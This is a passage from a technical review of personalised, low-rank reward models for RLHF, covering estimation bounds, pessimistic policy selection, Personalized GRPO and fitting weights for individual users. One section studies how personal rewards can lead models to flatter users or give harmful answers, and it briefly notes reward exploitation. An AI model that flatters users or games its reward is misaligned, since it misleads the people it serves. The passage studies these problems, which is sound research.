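where B_x and B_φ are the maximum lengths of a context and an embedding, and γ depends on the largest reward that the model allows. The number λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of zzᵀ, where z is the vector of all products xᵢdⱼ. It measures how much the data vary in the direction where they vary least.

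If x and d both have length one, the squares of the 204,800 products add up to one. The eigenvalues therefore also add up to one, so the smallest is at most 1/204,800. It equals 1/204,800 when the features are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in all directions. Even in this favourable case, the bound contains a factor of d_x d_φ.

Part of that factor only reflects the units. With such short feature vectors, Θ has to be large to produce ordinary reward gaps, and an error in Θ causes a typical error in the reward gap that is √204,800, or about 453, times smaller. After this conversion the bound is of order

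√[d_x d_φ r log((d_x + d_φ)/δ) / n].

This is larger than the full matrix's rate of √(d_x d_φ/n), so the theorem doesn't show that the low-rank estimate is better. Rescaling the features to unit variance doesn't help, because it raises λ_min to 1 but also raises B_x B_φ to about 453.

The formal theorem has a more basic problem with small datasets, because its λ_min is computed from the collected comparisons. With fewer than 204,800 comparisons, some direction has no data, so λ_min is zero and the bound is infinite. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee when data is scarce, which is when a developer most needs the low-rank assumption.

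These are weaknesses of the proof more than of the method. The proof requires the likelihood to be curved in every direction, but its key step needs curvature only between pairs of low-rank matrices, which is possible with far fewer comparisons. The proof also uses a worst-case bound on the noise. When the contexts spread evenly over 50 directions, the same inequality gives a noise level √50 times smaller. The rate then becomes √(r d_φ log((d_x + d_φ)/δ)/n), which matches the parameter count apart from the logarithm.

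Other low-rank guarantees also depend heavily on the features. In *Efficient Low-Rank Matrix Estimation, Experimental Design, and Arm-Set-Dependent Low-Rank Bandits*, Jang, Zhang and Jun (2024) calculate the constant in the squared-error bound for their own estimator of a d × d matrix. The constant is of order d² or d³, depending on which of two standard measures limits the size of the features.

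*GL-LowPopArt* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) extends that estimator to yes-or-no outcomes. For features of at most unit length, its upper bound on the squared error is smaller than the bound for the nuclear-norm fit by a factor of at least d_x d_φ, although both bounds are proportional to r/n. The comparison assumes that the experimenter can choose which features to sample.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a low-rank matrix to link the features of two responses, which lets the model represent cyclic preferences. One of its bounds on lost performance contains the rank but no explicit dimension. The bound divides by the square of a constant that depends on the available responses, so it can still be large when those responses cover some directions poorly.

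### Finding a starting point

The theorem's requirement for a good initial estimate is hard to meet. In the proof, c₂ cannot exceed about 0.7, so in the rank-3 simulation the initial estimate must be within 0.14 of a true matrix whose overall size is 6.

Lee and colleagues start gradient descent from the unrestricted maximum-likelihood estimate. A rough calculation from the amount of data per response suggests that this estimate is about 2.5 away from the truth when two thirds of the comparisons involve the same pair of responses, even with 10,000 comparisons. Their method still performed best in these simulations, so gradient descent seems to work from much worse starting points than the theorem allows.

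A larger problem is how much data the unrestricted fit needs. They note that it gives a good starting point when the sample is large enough, but a developer with that much data can already estimate the full matrix reasonably well. With 204,800 entries and 100,000 comparisons, the unrestricted estimate doesn't exist. The leading directions of whatever matrix the optimiser returns may still be useful, but no theorem covers this case.

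The simplest fix is to add a ridge penalty and keep the r strongest directions of the resulting estimate. The penalty most strongly shrinks directions that the data cover poorly, so rare tastes may already be missing from this estimate.

Zheng and Lafferty use a method for matrix completion that needs less computation. They set the missing entries to zero, rescale the observed ones to compensate, and use the leading directions of the resulting matrix as a starting point. They prove that gradient descent converges from this starting point if enough entries are observed. *Nonconvex Rectangular Matrix Completion via Gradient Descent without ℓ₂,∞ Regularization* (2019) uses the same kind of starting point.

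The equivalent for comparisons is to add up the matrices xᵢdᵢᵀ, where dᵢ is the chosen embedding minus the rejected one, and keep the r strongest directions of the sum. This takes one pass through the data and amounts to a single gradient step from Θ = 0. The directions are reliable only if users and response pairs are independent and the developer first rescales the features to be uncorrelated with equal variances. Otherwise, the sum mostly reflects which features vary most. The matrix-completion proof doesn't apply to comparisons.

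*GL-LowPopArt* starts from the nuclear-norm fit, which exists even when the unrestricted one doesn't. It then corrects the estimate with a second batch of data and sets small singular values to zero, without requiring the rank to be known. But the correction requires inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every entry of Θ, so it has the same memory problem as the full model. The theory also requires a lot of data in the first stage, because the sufficient number of comparisons includes the inverse cube of the smallest eigenvalue, a factor of more than 8 × 10¹⁵ for isotropic unit-length features.

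For a real reward model, it is probably most practical to compute a nuclear-norm or ridge fit, then run gradient descent from that fit and from several random starting points. If the runs reach similar likelihoods and predictions on held-out users, the starting point is unlikely to matter much.

### Whose preferences a low rank removes

No real population will have a Θ of exactly rank 5. Fan and colleagues allow for this by limiting a sum of powers of the singular values instead of the number of non-zero singular values. For example, if the sum of the singular values' square roots is bounded, halving the error bound takes about six times as many comparisons, compared with four times as many for an exactly low-rank matrix. The bound applies to the error over the whole matrix, which can be small even if the model is badly wrong about a few people.

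Suppose that four groups of users each care about one quality that no other group cares about. Differences between responses in these four qualities are uncorrelated, and each has a variance of one.

| What the group wants | Share of comparisons | Strength of taste | Share × strength² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical detail | 50% | 1 | 0.50 |
| Brevity | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
| Humour | 19% | 1 | 0.19 |
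| A layout that works with a screen reader | 1% | 4 | 0.16 |

The last column gives the average squared error in the reward gap from leaving out that taste. The best rank-3 approximation therefore drops the screen-reader users' taste, although their preference is four times as strong as anyone else's. The likelihood gives that taste even less influence than the table suggests, because the logistic curve is nearly flat for strong preferences.

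For these users, the rank-3 model predicts an even split on every pair, but they would 98% of the time choose a response that is one unit better for a screen reader. Average accuracy falls by at most half a percentage point, so the loss would barely show in an overall test. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions doesn't help while the rank stays at 3.

An information criterion may not favour adding the missing direction either. With 100,000 comparisons, a group that supplies 1% of them makes 1,000 choices. Going from coin-flip predictions to perfect ones for those choices would raise the log-likelihood by 1,000 × log 2, or 693. In the running example, a sixth direction has to raise it by 4,760, so the criterion would reject the direction however strong the group's preference. With a million comparisons, the required gain is about 5,700 and the group could contribute up to 6,900,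 so the direction might narrowly qualify if the group's choices were very predictable.

Each group's share here is its share of the training comparisons, which the developer can change. If screen-reader users supplied 20% of the comparisons, their direction would be the strongest of the four. Giving more weight to their existing choices affects the fit similarly but also magnifies the noise in a small sample.

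Another option is to add a separate row of weights for the group on top of UVᵀ. The convergence result that Lee and colleagues adapt originally covered a low-rank matrix plus a sparse component, so this doesn't change their method much. But the extra row has 4,096 weights, and 1,000 comparisons are too few to estimate them without a strong penalty. Whichever option a developer chooses, comparing ranks by their held-out accuracy within each group would reveal a loss that the overall average hides, if the records identify the group.

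## Choosing and training responses with an uncertain personal reward

The estimated interaction matrix gives every response a score for every user. These scores contain errors, which are largest for the kinds of user and response that the comparisons rarely covered. A system that always returns the highest-scoring response will tend to choose responses whose scores are overestimated.

### One answer per user, or one for everyone

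Lee and colleagues consider two kinds of policy. A personalised policy π(x, s) sees both the user's context and the prompt. Its value is the average reward

J(π) = E[R(x, s, π(x, s))].

A population policy π(s) sees only the prompt, so everyone who sends that prompt gets the same response. Its value is

J(π) = E[R(x, s, π(s))].

Both averages are over the users and prompts that the system will serve, which may differ from those in the training data.

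In the star example, suppose one user in ten is a scientist and the rest are children. The personalised policy gives scientists the plasma answer, with a reward of 2.5, and children the glowing ball answer, with a reward of 1.0, so its value is 1.15. The best population policy gives everyone the glowing ball answer and has a value of 0.85. The sub-optimality gap compares a policy only with the best policy of the same kind, so this population policy has a gap of zero even though scientists would much prefer the plasma answer.

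The best population policy depends on how one user's rewards compare with another's, which preference comparisons can't fully determine. This problem doesn't affect the best personalised policy, because it only ranks responses for one user at a time.

### Why the highest estimate is often a mistake

Suppose a user would get a reward of 1 from a familiar kind of answer and 0 from each of nine unusual ones. The data cover the familiar answer well, so its estimated reward has a standard error of 0.1, while the other nine estimates have independent errors with a standard error of 1. At least one of the nine will have a higher estimate than the familiar answer about 79% of the time. A greedy policy, which picks the answer with the highest estimate, will therefore usually choose wrongly, even though each estimate is unbiased.

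Zhu and colleagues prove that more data doesn't always fix this. They construct a problem with four possible responses in which the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. This can happen when nearly all the comparisons involve the same few responses. A poor response that people have compared only once may have won by luck, and more comparisons between other responses won't correct its score.

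Pessimism replaces each estimate with the lowest reward that is still plausible given the data. For a linear reward, this amounts to subtracting a penalty:

pessimistic reward = estimated reward − C √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z).

Here z is the vector of products of user and response features, Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the comparisons, and C is the width of the confidence set. The square root is large when the compared pairs rarely differed in the direction of z. In the example above, subtracting two standard errors from every estimate reduces the chance of a wrong choice from 79% to about 2%. In the four-response problem, the loss of the pessimistic policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

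Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference point for z. Typical responses then have almost no penalty, and an unusual response has to look clearly better before the policy chooses it. They also see the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model as a form of pessimism, because it keeps the language model near responses that the data cover. But that penalty ignores how much data there is on each kind of user.

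The penalty can stop the policy from acting on a minority's preferences. In the earlier example, chemists' taste for structural formulas had a coverage factor of 100, and a taste shared by all users had a factor of 10. With C = 0.02, the penalty is 2 for the chemists' taste and 0.2 for the shared one. If formulas seem to add 1 to the reward in both cases, the policy will act on the shared taste but not on the chemists' taste. Chemists will then get much the same answers as everyone else, which protects them from a bad guess about what they like.

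### Pessimism in a reduced subspace

This calculation needs a lot of memory because the full matrix Σ takes up 335 GB with 50 user features and 4,096 response features. Lee and colleagues' algorithm, Pessimism in Reduced Subspace (PRS), first uses the low rank of Θ to shrink the problem. It takes the singular value decomposition of the low-rank estimate, which gives r user directions and r response directions. It then extends these to two full sets of perpendicular directions, Û for users and V̂ for responses, with the original r directions first in each set.

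**Rotate.** The algorithm expresses the unknown true matrix in these coordinates, as ÛᵀΘV̂. If the estimated directions were exactly right, only the top-left r × r block would contain anything. Suppose instead that Θ has rank one and strength 6, and that the estimated user direction and response direction are each wrong by 0.1 radians, or about six degrees. With two features on each side, the rotated matrix is

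| | Estimated response direction | Remaining response direction |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated user direction | 5.94 | 0.60 |
| Remaining user direction | 0.60 | 0.06 |

The off-diagonal entries are each proportional to one error, while the bottom-right entry is proportional to the product of both. PRS sets the bottom-right block to zero and keeps the other three, so it can still correct errors in the estimated directions. With 50 and 4,096 features and rank 5, it keeps 20,705 of the 204,800 entries.

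The remaining entries form an ordinary vector of coefficients. The algorithm refits them by logistic regression, using comparisons it didn't use to find the directions. This problem is convex, so the starting point no longer matters.

**Build the confidence set.** PRS considers all coefficient vectors θ close enough to the new estimate θ̂:

√[(θ − θ̂)ᵀW(θ − θ̂)] ≤ C,

where W is the reduced version of Σ. At eight bytes per entry, W takes up 3.4 GB, about a hundredth of the memory for the full matrix.

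**Penalise.** For each user and prompt, the system chooses the response with the largest θ̂ᵀz − C√(zᵀW⁻¹z), where z now contains only the products for the remaining entries. A population policy averages this score over the users who send the prompt. In the theory, the penalty applies to the overall average. Penalising each case separately is slightly more cautious but much easier to compute.

In practice, Lee and colleagues set C to a constant times √[(d_x + d_φ)r/n]. They tried constants of 1, 5 and 10 in simulations and chose 5, because pessimism helped little with 1 and the policy was too cautious with 10. They could compare these because they knew the true rewards, so a developer with real users would have to choose the constant some other way. The formula also omits the theory's term for errors in the estimated directions, so the constant has to allow for those errors.

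### What the bound guarantees

The main theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the sub-optimality gap is at most of order

C* √{[(d_x + d_φ)r + log(1/δ)]/n}.

The coverage factor C* is √(z*ᵀW⁻¹z*), where z* is the average of the reduced z when every user gets the best response. For 100,000 comparisons and rank 5, the square root is about 0.46, compared with 1.43 for the full matrix. Lee and colleagues show that rotating the features leaves C* unchanged and that removing some of them can't increase it.

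Pessimism only requires the data to cover the best responses, because the penalty keeps the policy away from bad responses with little data. But if the best response for some users has little data, the policy will probably avoid it too, and C* will be large.

The guarantee has the same weakness as the estimation theorem behind it. The theory bounds the dropped block by a constant times σ₁/σ_r² times the squared error of the first estimate, where σ₁ and σ_r are the largest and smallest non-zero singular values of Θ. In the rank-3 simulation, σ₁/σ_r² is about 4,200. This makes the bound much too pessimistic, since missing the weakest direction completely would leave out a part of Θ with a strength of only 0.04. The resulting term shrinks faster than the main one as n grows, but it also contains 1/λ_min². Because λ_min is zero with fewer than 204,800 comparisons, the theorem gives no guarantee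 for the example with 100,000.

Lee and colleagues also leave out Zhu and colleagues' reference point. Features that are the same for both responses in every pair then make W impossible to invert, so software has to add a small ridge term or ignore those directions.

### Tests on simulated users

The simulations use 20 user features, ten possible responses and 29 response features. Nine of the 29 identify the response and the other 20 describe the prompt. Lee and colleagues vary the rank (1, 3 or 5) and the number of comparisons (from 1,000 to 10,000), and repeat each simulation 20 times. They compare PRS with a greedy policy and a pessimistic policy, both based on the unrestricted matrix.

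PRS had the smallest sub-optimality gap in every setting, and the greedy policy had the largest. PRS's gap was close to zero at rank 1. Its lead shrank as the rank rose, and grew when more of the comparisons involved the same two responses. Since both pessimistic policies beat the greedy one and PRS beat the other pessimistic policy, pessimism and low rank both seem to help.

The problem is small, however. Because the prompt features cancel, only 180 entries of the full matrix affect any choice, and a rank-3 model reduces these to 78 free parameters. With 1,000 comparisons, the unrestricted estimate often has no finite value, so some of PRS's lead there may come from a weak baseline. A full matrix with a ridge penalty would have been a stronger one. The experiments use all the data both to find the directions and to refit the coefficients. This worked better than splitting the data, but the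 theorem assumes a split.

A second test uses PersonalLLM, the benchmark with eight responses per prompt and ten reward-model scores per response. Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) built it from open-ended prompts that have many high-quality answers, with 9,402 prompts for training and 1,000 for testing. They use the reward models to simulate a large population because asking a language model to play people with different attributes produced preferences that were too similar. *PAFO* (2026) describes the usual way to simulate a user, which is to draw ten random weights from a Dirichlet distribution, so that they are non-negative and add up to one. The user's reward is then the weighted sum of the ten scores, which act as basis rewards.

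Lee and colleagues generated their own contexts, low-rank Θ and choices, as in their simulations, instead of using those simulated users. The low-rank assumption therefore held by construction. PRS again had the smallest gaps, and it stayed stable when they added irrelevant noise to φ, while the other two policies got worse. This is useful evidence that the algorithm can handle realistic response scores.

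### Getting the reward into a language model

The formula for the best language model under the penalised objective still holds with R(x, s, a) in place of R(s, a). The simulated policies choose from a short list of responses, but a language model can write far too many to compute the formula for each one, so developers approximate it.

Best-of-N sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of N responses, needs no training. Supporting a new user only requires a new weight vector, but each answer takes N times as much computation to generate. A larger N also makes it more likely that a response is chosen because of an error in its reward. If the errors are independent of the true rewards and both are normally distributed with the same spread, half of the apparent gain is real on average. If unusual responses have much larger errors, a larger N can make the chosen answer worse.

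*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses this problem, taking the learned reward as given. Its alternative to best-of-N uses a form of rejection sampling that penalises moving far from the starting model's probabilities. The method's guarantee depends on how well the starting model covers good responses, so a developer needs a starting model that sometimes writes what a user likes, as well as comparisons that show what the user likes.

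Steering applies the reward while the language model is writing, by raising the probability of words that seem likely to lead to a high score. This avoids writing N complete answers, but the reward model has to judge unfinished text, which it may never have seen in training. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026) note in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* that such methods need a reward model that captures the user's preferences accurately while the answer is being written. Describing the user in the prompt is simpler, but relies on the language model already knowing how to respond to the description.

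Further training can teach a language model to tailor its responses to each user. The model receives the user's context along with the prompt, writes a response, and learns from that user's reward. The same weights then work for every user and produce an answer in a single attempt, but developers have to retrain the model if the reward changes much.

### Normalising rewards within preference clusters

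Many developers now train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes a group of G responses, and the algorithm converts each reward Rᵢ into an advantage,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean)/(group standard deviation).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Wang and colleagues argue that this favours common or easily satisfied preferences. Their method, Personalized GRPO, divides users into clusters and uses the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards so far in the user's cluster:

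Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − cluster mean)/(cluster standard deviation).

A response with a modest reward can then count as a success for users who are hard to please.

Their explanation is only partly convincing. In their algorithm, all G responses are for the same user and prompt, so ordinary GRPO doesn't compare a minority's rewards with the majority's. In their example, where responses either pass or fail, the average size of the advantage under standard GRPO is 1.0 for a cluster with a 50% pass rate, but only 0.6 for clusters with pass rates of 10% or 90%. The new formula gives the same numbers for those pass rates.

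The two methods differ more clearly when every response in a group fails, which happens 43% of the time with eight responses and a 10% pass rate. Standard GRPO then gives every response an advantage of zero, so the group provides no training signal, whereas Personalized GRPO gives each response an advantage of −0.33.

The main test used MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings. Given a user's age, gender, occupation and viewing history, the model had to pick the film that the user watched next. The researchers formed ten clusters from the demographic features. In one comparison, with the language model Qwen3-8B, the results were:

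| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| GRPO normalised by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning, which infers hidden preferences | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| Personalized GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

Only Personalized GRPO had a statistically significant gain over GRPO. Its lead was smaller in a separate test with four candidate films, at 65.8% against 63.8%. Assigning users to clusters at random removed the benefit, so the clusters have to reflect real similarities between users.

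Wang and colleagues also trained models to write synthetic music reviews, book reviews from Goodreads, and descriptions of the next song a listener would play. With Qwen3-8B, a measure of word overlap with the reference text rose from 0.608 to 0.627 for music reviews, from 0.608 to 0.614 for book reviews, and from 0.434 to 0.465 for song descriptions. A separate language-model judge preferred the new method's text in every cluster on the two real datasets. However, the Goodreads clusters were based on the reviews' star ratings, which reflect the review more than the reader's lasting taste.

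None of these rewards came from human comparisons between responses, which RLHF typically uses. A reward learned from such comparisons can contain an arbitrary amount f(s) that depends only on the prompt. Standard GRPO removes f(s) by subtracting the mean reward for that prompt. Personalized GRPO subtracts a mean over many prompts, so f(s) stays in the advantage and adds noise to training. A developer could avoid this by first subtracting the reward of a reference response to the same prompt.

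### When users prefer flattery or harmful answers

Even an accurate personal reward can lead to bad answers. Suppose 1% of users prefer a harmful answer to a refusal by 5 points, and everyone else prefers the refusal by 5 points. A pooled reward favours the refusal, but an accurate personal reward favours the harmful answer for the 1%. Likewise, if a user consistently chooses answers that agree with them, an accurate personal reward favours agreement. Pessimism about uncertain rewards doesn't help, because a user's taste for flattery may be among the clearest patterns in the data.

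Some of the best evidence on flattery comes from *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). They wrote 3,298 messages to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular fictional user, and counted how often it agreed when it should have corrected or challenged the claim. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user before the message raised the rate for all 14 models, by 0.3 to 21.4 percentage points, with an average of 7.0. A profile of a different person made little difference, so longer prompts alone don't explain the effect. However, the models were given a description of the user but weren't trained on personal rewards in the experiment.

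Human comparisons show a weaker pattern. In the HH-RLHF dataset, the chosen response was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9%. The difference was 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. A small average difference is less reassuring for personal rewards than for a shared one, because the average could combine people who enjoy flattery with people who dislike it, and a personal reward would learn to favour flattery for the first group.

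Training can amplify this tendency. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with GRPO, using an automated judge whose instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness or social harmony. Inappropriate agreement reached 39.9%, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values. They deliberately chose 20 values likely to cause the problem, so the result doesn't show how common it is.

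In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate reward model for each user, starting from one already trained for safety and reasoning. Performance on tests of those abilities fell by up to 20% with simulated users from PersonalLLM and another dataset, but hardly changed with real annotators' choices between summaries. They call this loss a "personalization tax". The tests measured which answers the reward models preferred. Fine-tuning the whole network on one user's choices may also make it forget what it had learned. This risk is smaller when the embedding stays fixed and only the final weights change.

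*One Adapts to Any* (2026) warns that a reward learned from a few narrow choices is easier to exploit, because a language model may learn to produce responses that score well without giving the user what they want.

### Keeping some rewards common to all users

The usual reply is that personalisation needn't apply to everything. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) write the reward as a personal part plus a shared part that subtracts K from anything unsafe. For a single response, if K is more than twice the largest absolute personal reward, every user prefers every safe response to every unsafe one. For example, if personal rewards range from −3 to 3, any K above 6 is enough. Lin and Brown prove that, under this condition, a single reward fitted to unlimited comparisons ranks all safe responses above all unsafe ones.

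Extracting the shared part is harder. A reward fitted to everyone's choices also contains the majority's tastes, so adding it to another reward adds those tastes too, and the result depends heavily on how much weight it gets. Lin and Brown instead learn several ways of behaving that suit different users and all avoid unsafe actions, then let the system combine only those. In a small test with one question and three kinds of answer, this reduced the harm score from 0.24 to zero, but it also reduced the task reward from 0.95 to 0.75. Randomly flipping some of the users' choices made the method less safe in their control experiments.

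In the bilinear model, a shared preference belongs in the constant's row of Θ, but the other rows can cancel it for some users. A developer with a separate safety score could give it the same weight for everyone. *One Adapts to Any* suggests using a shared safety model to filter or constrain the output instead. With best-of-N sampling, the system could discard unsafe candidates first and use the personal reward only to rank the rest.

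This reply works better for harm than for flattery, because Lin and Brown's argument requires all users to agree. On invalid moral and interpersonal claims, users in Chatbot Arena chose the more agreeable response 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, users chose the more agreeable response 2.3 points less often. Developers who want every user to be told when they are wrong therefore can't rely on users' choices to supply that shared reward, and may have to set it themselves.

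## Learning each user's weights when no context is known

Many datasets record which person made each comparison but nothing else about that person. The bilinear model can use the identity alone by treating each user as a separate type. The context x is then a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the user's position and 0 everywhere else. Each user has their own row of Θ, so the matrix grows with every new user. With an embedding of 4,096 numbers, 1,000 users need 4.1 million weights.

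A low rank connects the rows, so that people can learn from one another's comparisons. Write Θ = WVᵀ, where W has one row of r numbers for each user, and call user i's row wᵢ. The reward for that user is

Rᵢ(s, a) = wᵢᵀVᵀφ(s, a).

V maps the embedding to r basis rewards, learned from all users' comparisons, and wᵢ contains the weight user i gives to each. With r = 5, a new user adds five parameters to the model instead of 4,096.

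| Users | Entries in the full matrix | Free parameters at rank 5 | Rank-5 parameters per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 163,840 | 20,655 | 516 |
| 1,000 | 4,096,000 | 25,455 | 25 |
| 100,000 | 409,600,000 | 520,455 | 5.2 |

The last column is roughly the minimum number of comparisons each person has to supply. This number falls as the user base grows, because the comparisons needed to learn V are divided among more people.

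### The link to collaborative ranking

Recommender systems have long used this idea for products and films. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, represent users' scores as a table with one row per user and one column per item. They observe only choices between pairs of items, and they assume that the table has low rank because people judge items by a few common features.

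They prove that the number of comparisons needed from each user is about

r(1 + number of items / number of users),

up to logarithmic factors. For 10,000 users, 1,000 items and rank 5, that is 5.5 comparisons. The guarantee is weaker than this suggests, since the logarithmic factor is about 87 here and there is also an unspecified constant. Still, a person modelled in isolation would need a number of comparisons that grows with the number of items.

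A language model can write too many responses for each to have its own column, so *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) replaces the columns with a function that computes the basis rewards from any prompt and response. In the simplest version, the function is a linear map from a fixed embedding, which gives exactly the formula above. *LoRe* also allows a small neural network on top of the embedding, or fine-tuning of the language model's earlier layers.

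### Fitting the basis and the weights together

When V and W are both unknown, the fitting problem isn't convex. For example, with one user, one basis reward and one comparison whose embedding difference is 1, the reward gap is the product wv. Both (w, v) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the observed choice a probability of 73%. Their midpoint, (0, 0), gives it 50%, but in a convex problem the midpoint could not fit worse than both endpoints.

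The two solutions make the same predictions, which is a simple case of the ambiguity described earlier for Θ = UVᵀ. Suppose one user has a weight of 2 on detail and 0 on brevity, and another has 0 and 2. If we replace the two basis rewards by their sum and their difference, the weights become (1, 1) and (1, −1). The users, who seemed to have nothing in common, now seem to agree about the first basis reward. A single learned weight therefore means little without its basis.

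*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called PReF. The method arranges the choices in a table with one row per user and one column per pair of responses, entering 1 if the user chose the first response and 0 otherwise. A singular value decomposition of this table provides starting values for the user weights and for the base scores of each pair. Training then adjusts both to maximise the likelihood. The starting values are approximate, because each choice is a noisy sign of the user's probability of choosing the first response, and because the model assumes that the table of log-odds, rather than the table of choices, has low rank. But results varied much more from run to run when training started from random values.

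They also found that either the weights or the base rewards tended to become very large, which made the model worse. PReF therefore penalises the squared user weights. This penalty doesn't fix the scale by itself, because halving all the weights and doubling all the base rewards cuts the penalty by three quarters without changing any prediction. Something else has to limit the base rewards, such as a penalty on the network or a limited number of training steps. Park and colleagues penalise both factors, which fixes the scale but not the rotation, because rotating the two factors together leaves both sums of squares unchanged.

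The decomposition is only useful if several people judge the same pairs. PRISM's participants did not, so Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate the users and produce 50 preferences for each prompt. The factorised reward doesn't need exact overlap, because V applies to any embedding. Bose and colleagues train it on PRISM's original choices. But when people judge only answers to their own prompts, differences in taste are harder to distinguish from differences in topic.

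### Mixtures and prototypes

LoRe instead fixes the scale of each user's weights by requiring them to be non-negative and sum to one. A user's reward is then a weighted average of the basis rewards.

Requiring each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one limits the preferences the model can represent. A user who dislikes long answers can't have a negative weight on a basis reward for length, so the model needs another basis reward that favours short answers. A user's reward gap between two responses also can't exceed the largest gap that any basis reward gives them. Even with this constraint, different sets of basis rewards can fit the data equally well. For example, if there are two basis rewards and every user's weight on the first is between 0.3 and 0.7, the mixtures at those two extremes could replace the original basis rewards without changing the fit.

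Bose and colleagues also divide each user's total loss by the number of comparisons that user made, so a user with 500 comparisons has no more influence on the basis than a user with five, even though five comparisons give a much noisier signal.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) represents each user as a weighted mix of K prototypes, again with non-negative weights that sum to one. In one version, PAL-A, each prototype is a point representing an ideal response. A user's own ideal is a weighted average of these points, and the best response is the one closest to it. This suits qualities that people want only up to a point. In the other version, PAL-B, each prototype is a function that converts a prompt into a direction in which responses improve. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is a special case of LoRe.

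PAL-A is also close to the bilinear model if it measures distance after a linear transformation of the embedding. The squared distance then expands into a term that is the same for all users, a term linear in the user's weights, and a term that cancels. If a neural network replaces the linear transformation, the reward is no longer linear in the weights, and fitting a new user may not be a convex problem.

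### Fitting five weights for a new user

A person who wasn't in the training data has no row in W. The usual solution is to keep the basis fixed, ask the person to make some comparisons, and fit only their weights, w. If g is the first response's basis rewards minus the second's, the person chooses the first with probability σ(wᵀg). This is logistic regression with r inputs and no intercept, so the problem is convex and any standard optimiser finds the same answer in a fraction of a second.

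Suppose there are five basis rewards with clear meanings, and a new user answers 20 questions. In each question, the responses differ by one unit in a single basis reward, and each basis reward gets four questions. The fit maximises the log-likelihood minus half the sum of the squared weights.

| Basis reward | Times the user chose the higher-scoring response | Weight without a penalty | Weight with the penalty |
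|---|---|---|---|
| Technical detail | 4 of 4 | infinite | 1.04 |
| Worked examples | 3 of 4 | 1.10 | 0.51 |
| Humour | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Brevity | 1 of 4 | −1.10 | −0.51 |
| Caveats | 0 of 4 | minus infinity | −1.04 |

For a new pair in which one answer is a unit more detailed and a unit less brief, the predicted gap is 1.04 + 0.51 = 1.55, so the user has an 82% chance of choosing that answer. In real questions, the two answers usually differ in several qualities at once, and the regression separates their effects.

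Twenty answers are enough to make useful predictions but not to determine the weights precisely. The penalty corresponds to a prior belief that each weight has a standard deviation of 1, and four answers reduce that standard deviation only to about 0.7.

LoRe couldn't represent this user with this basis, because two of the weights are negative. It would need basis rewards for "few caveats" and for longer answers.

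### Choosing which questions to ask

Questions are expensive when a person has to answer them before getting any benefit, so PReF tries to choose informative ones. After each answer, it computes the matrix

H = Σ p(1 − p)ggᵀ + βI,

where the sum is over the questions so far, p is the predicted probability of each choice, and β is the strength of the penalty. The uncertainty about a possible question is proportional to √(gᵀH⁻¹g). PReF picks the direction in which this is largest, then has the language model write one response that scores +½ in that direction and one that scores −½.

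In the example, suppose the user has answered all the questions except those about caveats. With β = 1, the entries of H are 2 for humour, 1.77 for detail and 1 for caveats. A unit difference therefore has an uncertainty of 0.71 for humour, 0.75 for detail and 1 for caveats, so the next question should be about caveats.

Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough to estimate a user's weights, and that 15 chosen questions worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The width of their theoretical confidence set grows exponentially with the number of base rewards, but this doesn't affect which question comes next because the width is the same for every candidate. A more practical limitation is that their rule for choosing questions selects one about the least certain weight, even if no plausible value of that weight would change which response the user should get.

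In *FaST*, Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues (2025) take a simpler approach and give every user the same questionnaire of fewer than 100 questions. They show GPT-4o all the questions and possible answers and ask it to name features on which the answers differ, such as humour. A smaller language model then scores every answer on each feature from 1 to 5. Because the features are fixed, the method only has to learn one weight per feature for each user, or 20 weights per user in their experiments.

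This avoids the non-convex problem and gives the basis rewards readable names. It also works with a single user, whose choices can stay on their own device. However, GPT-4o names the features without seeing anyone's choices, so it may miss a hard-to-describe quality that people disagree about. PReF and LoRe can find such a quality if enough people's choices reveal it.

### Learning features from many raters

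In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) proposed the same architecture as PReF and LoRe at about the same time. They train the whole language model to produce d reward features, jointly learn one weight vector for each rater, and freeze the features before adapting to new users. A developer can also add features by hand, such as safety or factual accuracy.

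The features have to be learned using a record of who made each choice. Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on pooled comparisons from simulated raters, then refitted only its last layer for each new user. This did no better than leaving the model unadapted, which supports the earlier concern that pooled training may discard the features on which people disagree.

Their theory concerns the difference between a model's average loss on the training data and its average loss over the whole population. With m raters who each make n comparisons, the variance of the training average is

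(within-rater variance / n + between-rater variance) / m.

Suppose the within-rater variance is 0.09 and the between-rater variance is 0.01. With 10,000 comparisons from 100 raters, the standard error is 0.010. With one comparison from each of 10,000 raters, it is 0.003. Collecting more comparisons from the same 100 raters would barely reduce the error, because the between-rater part shrinks only when raters are added.

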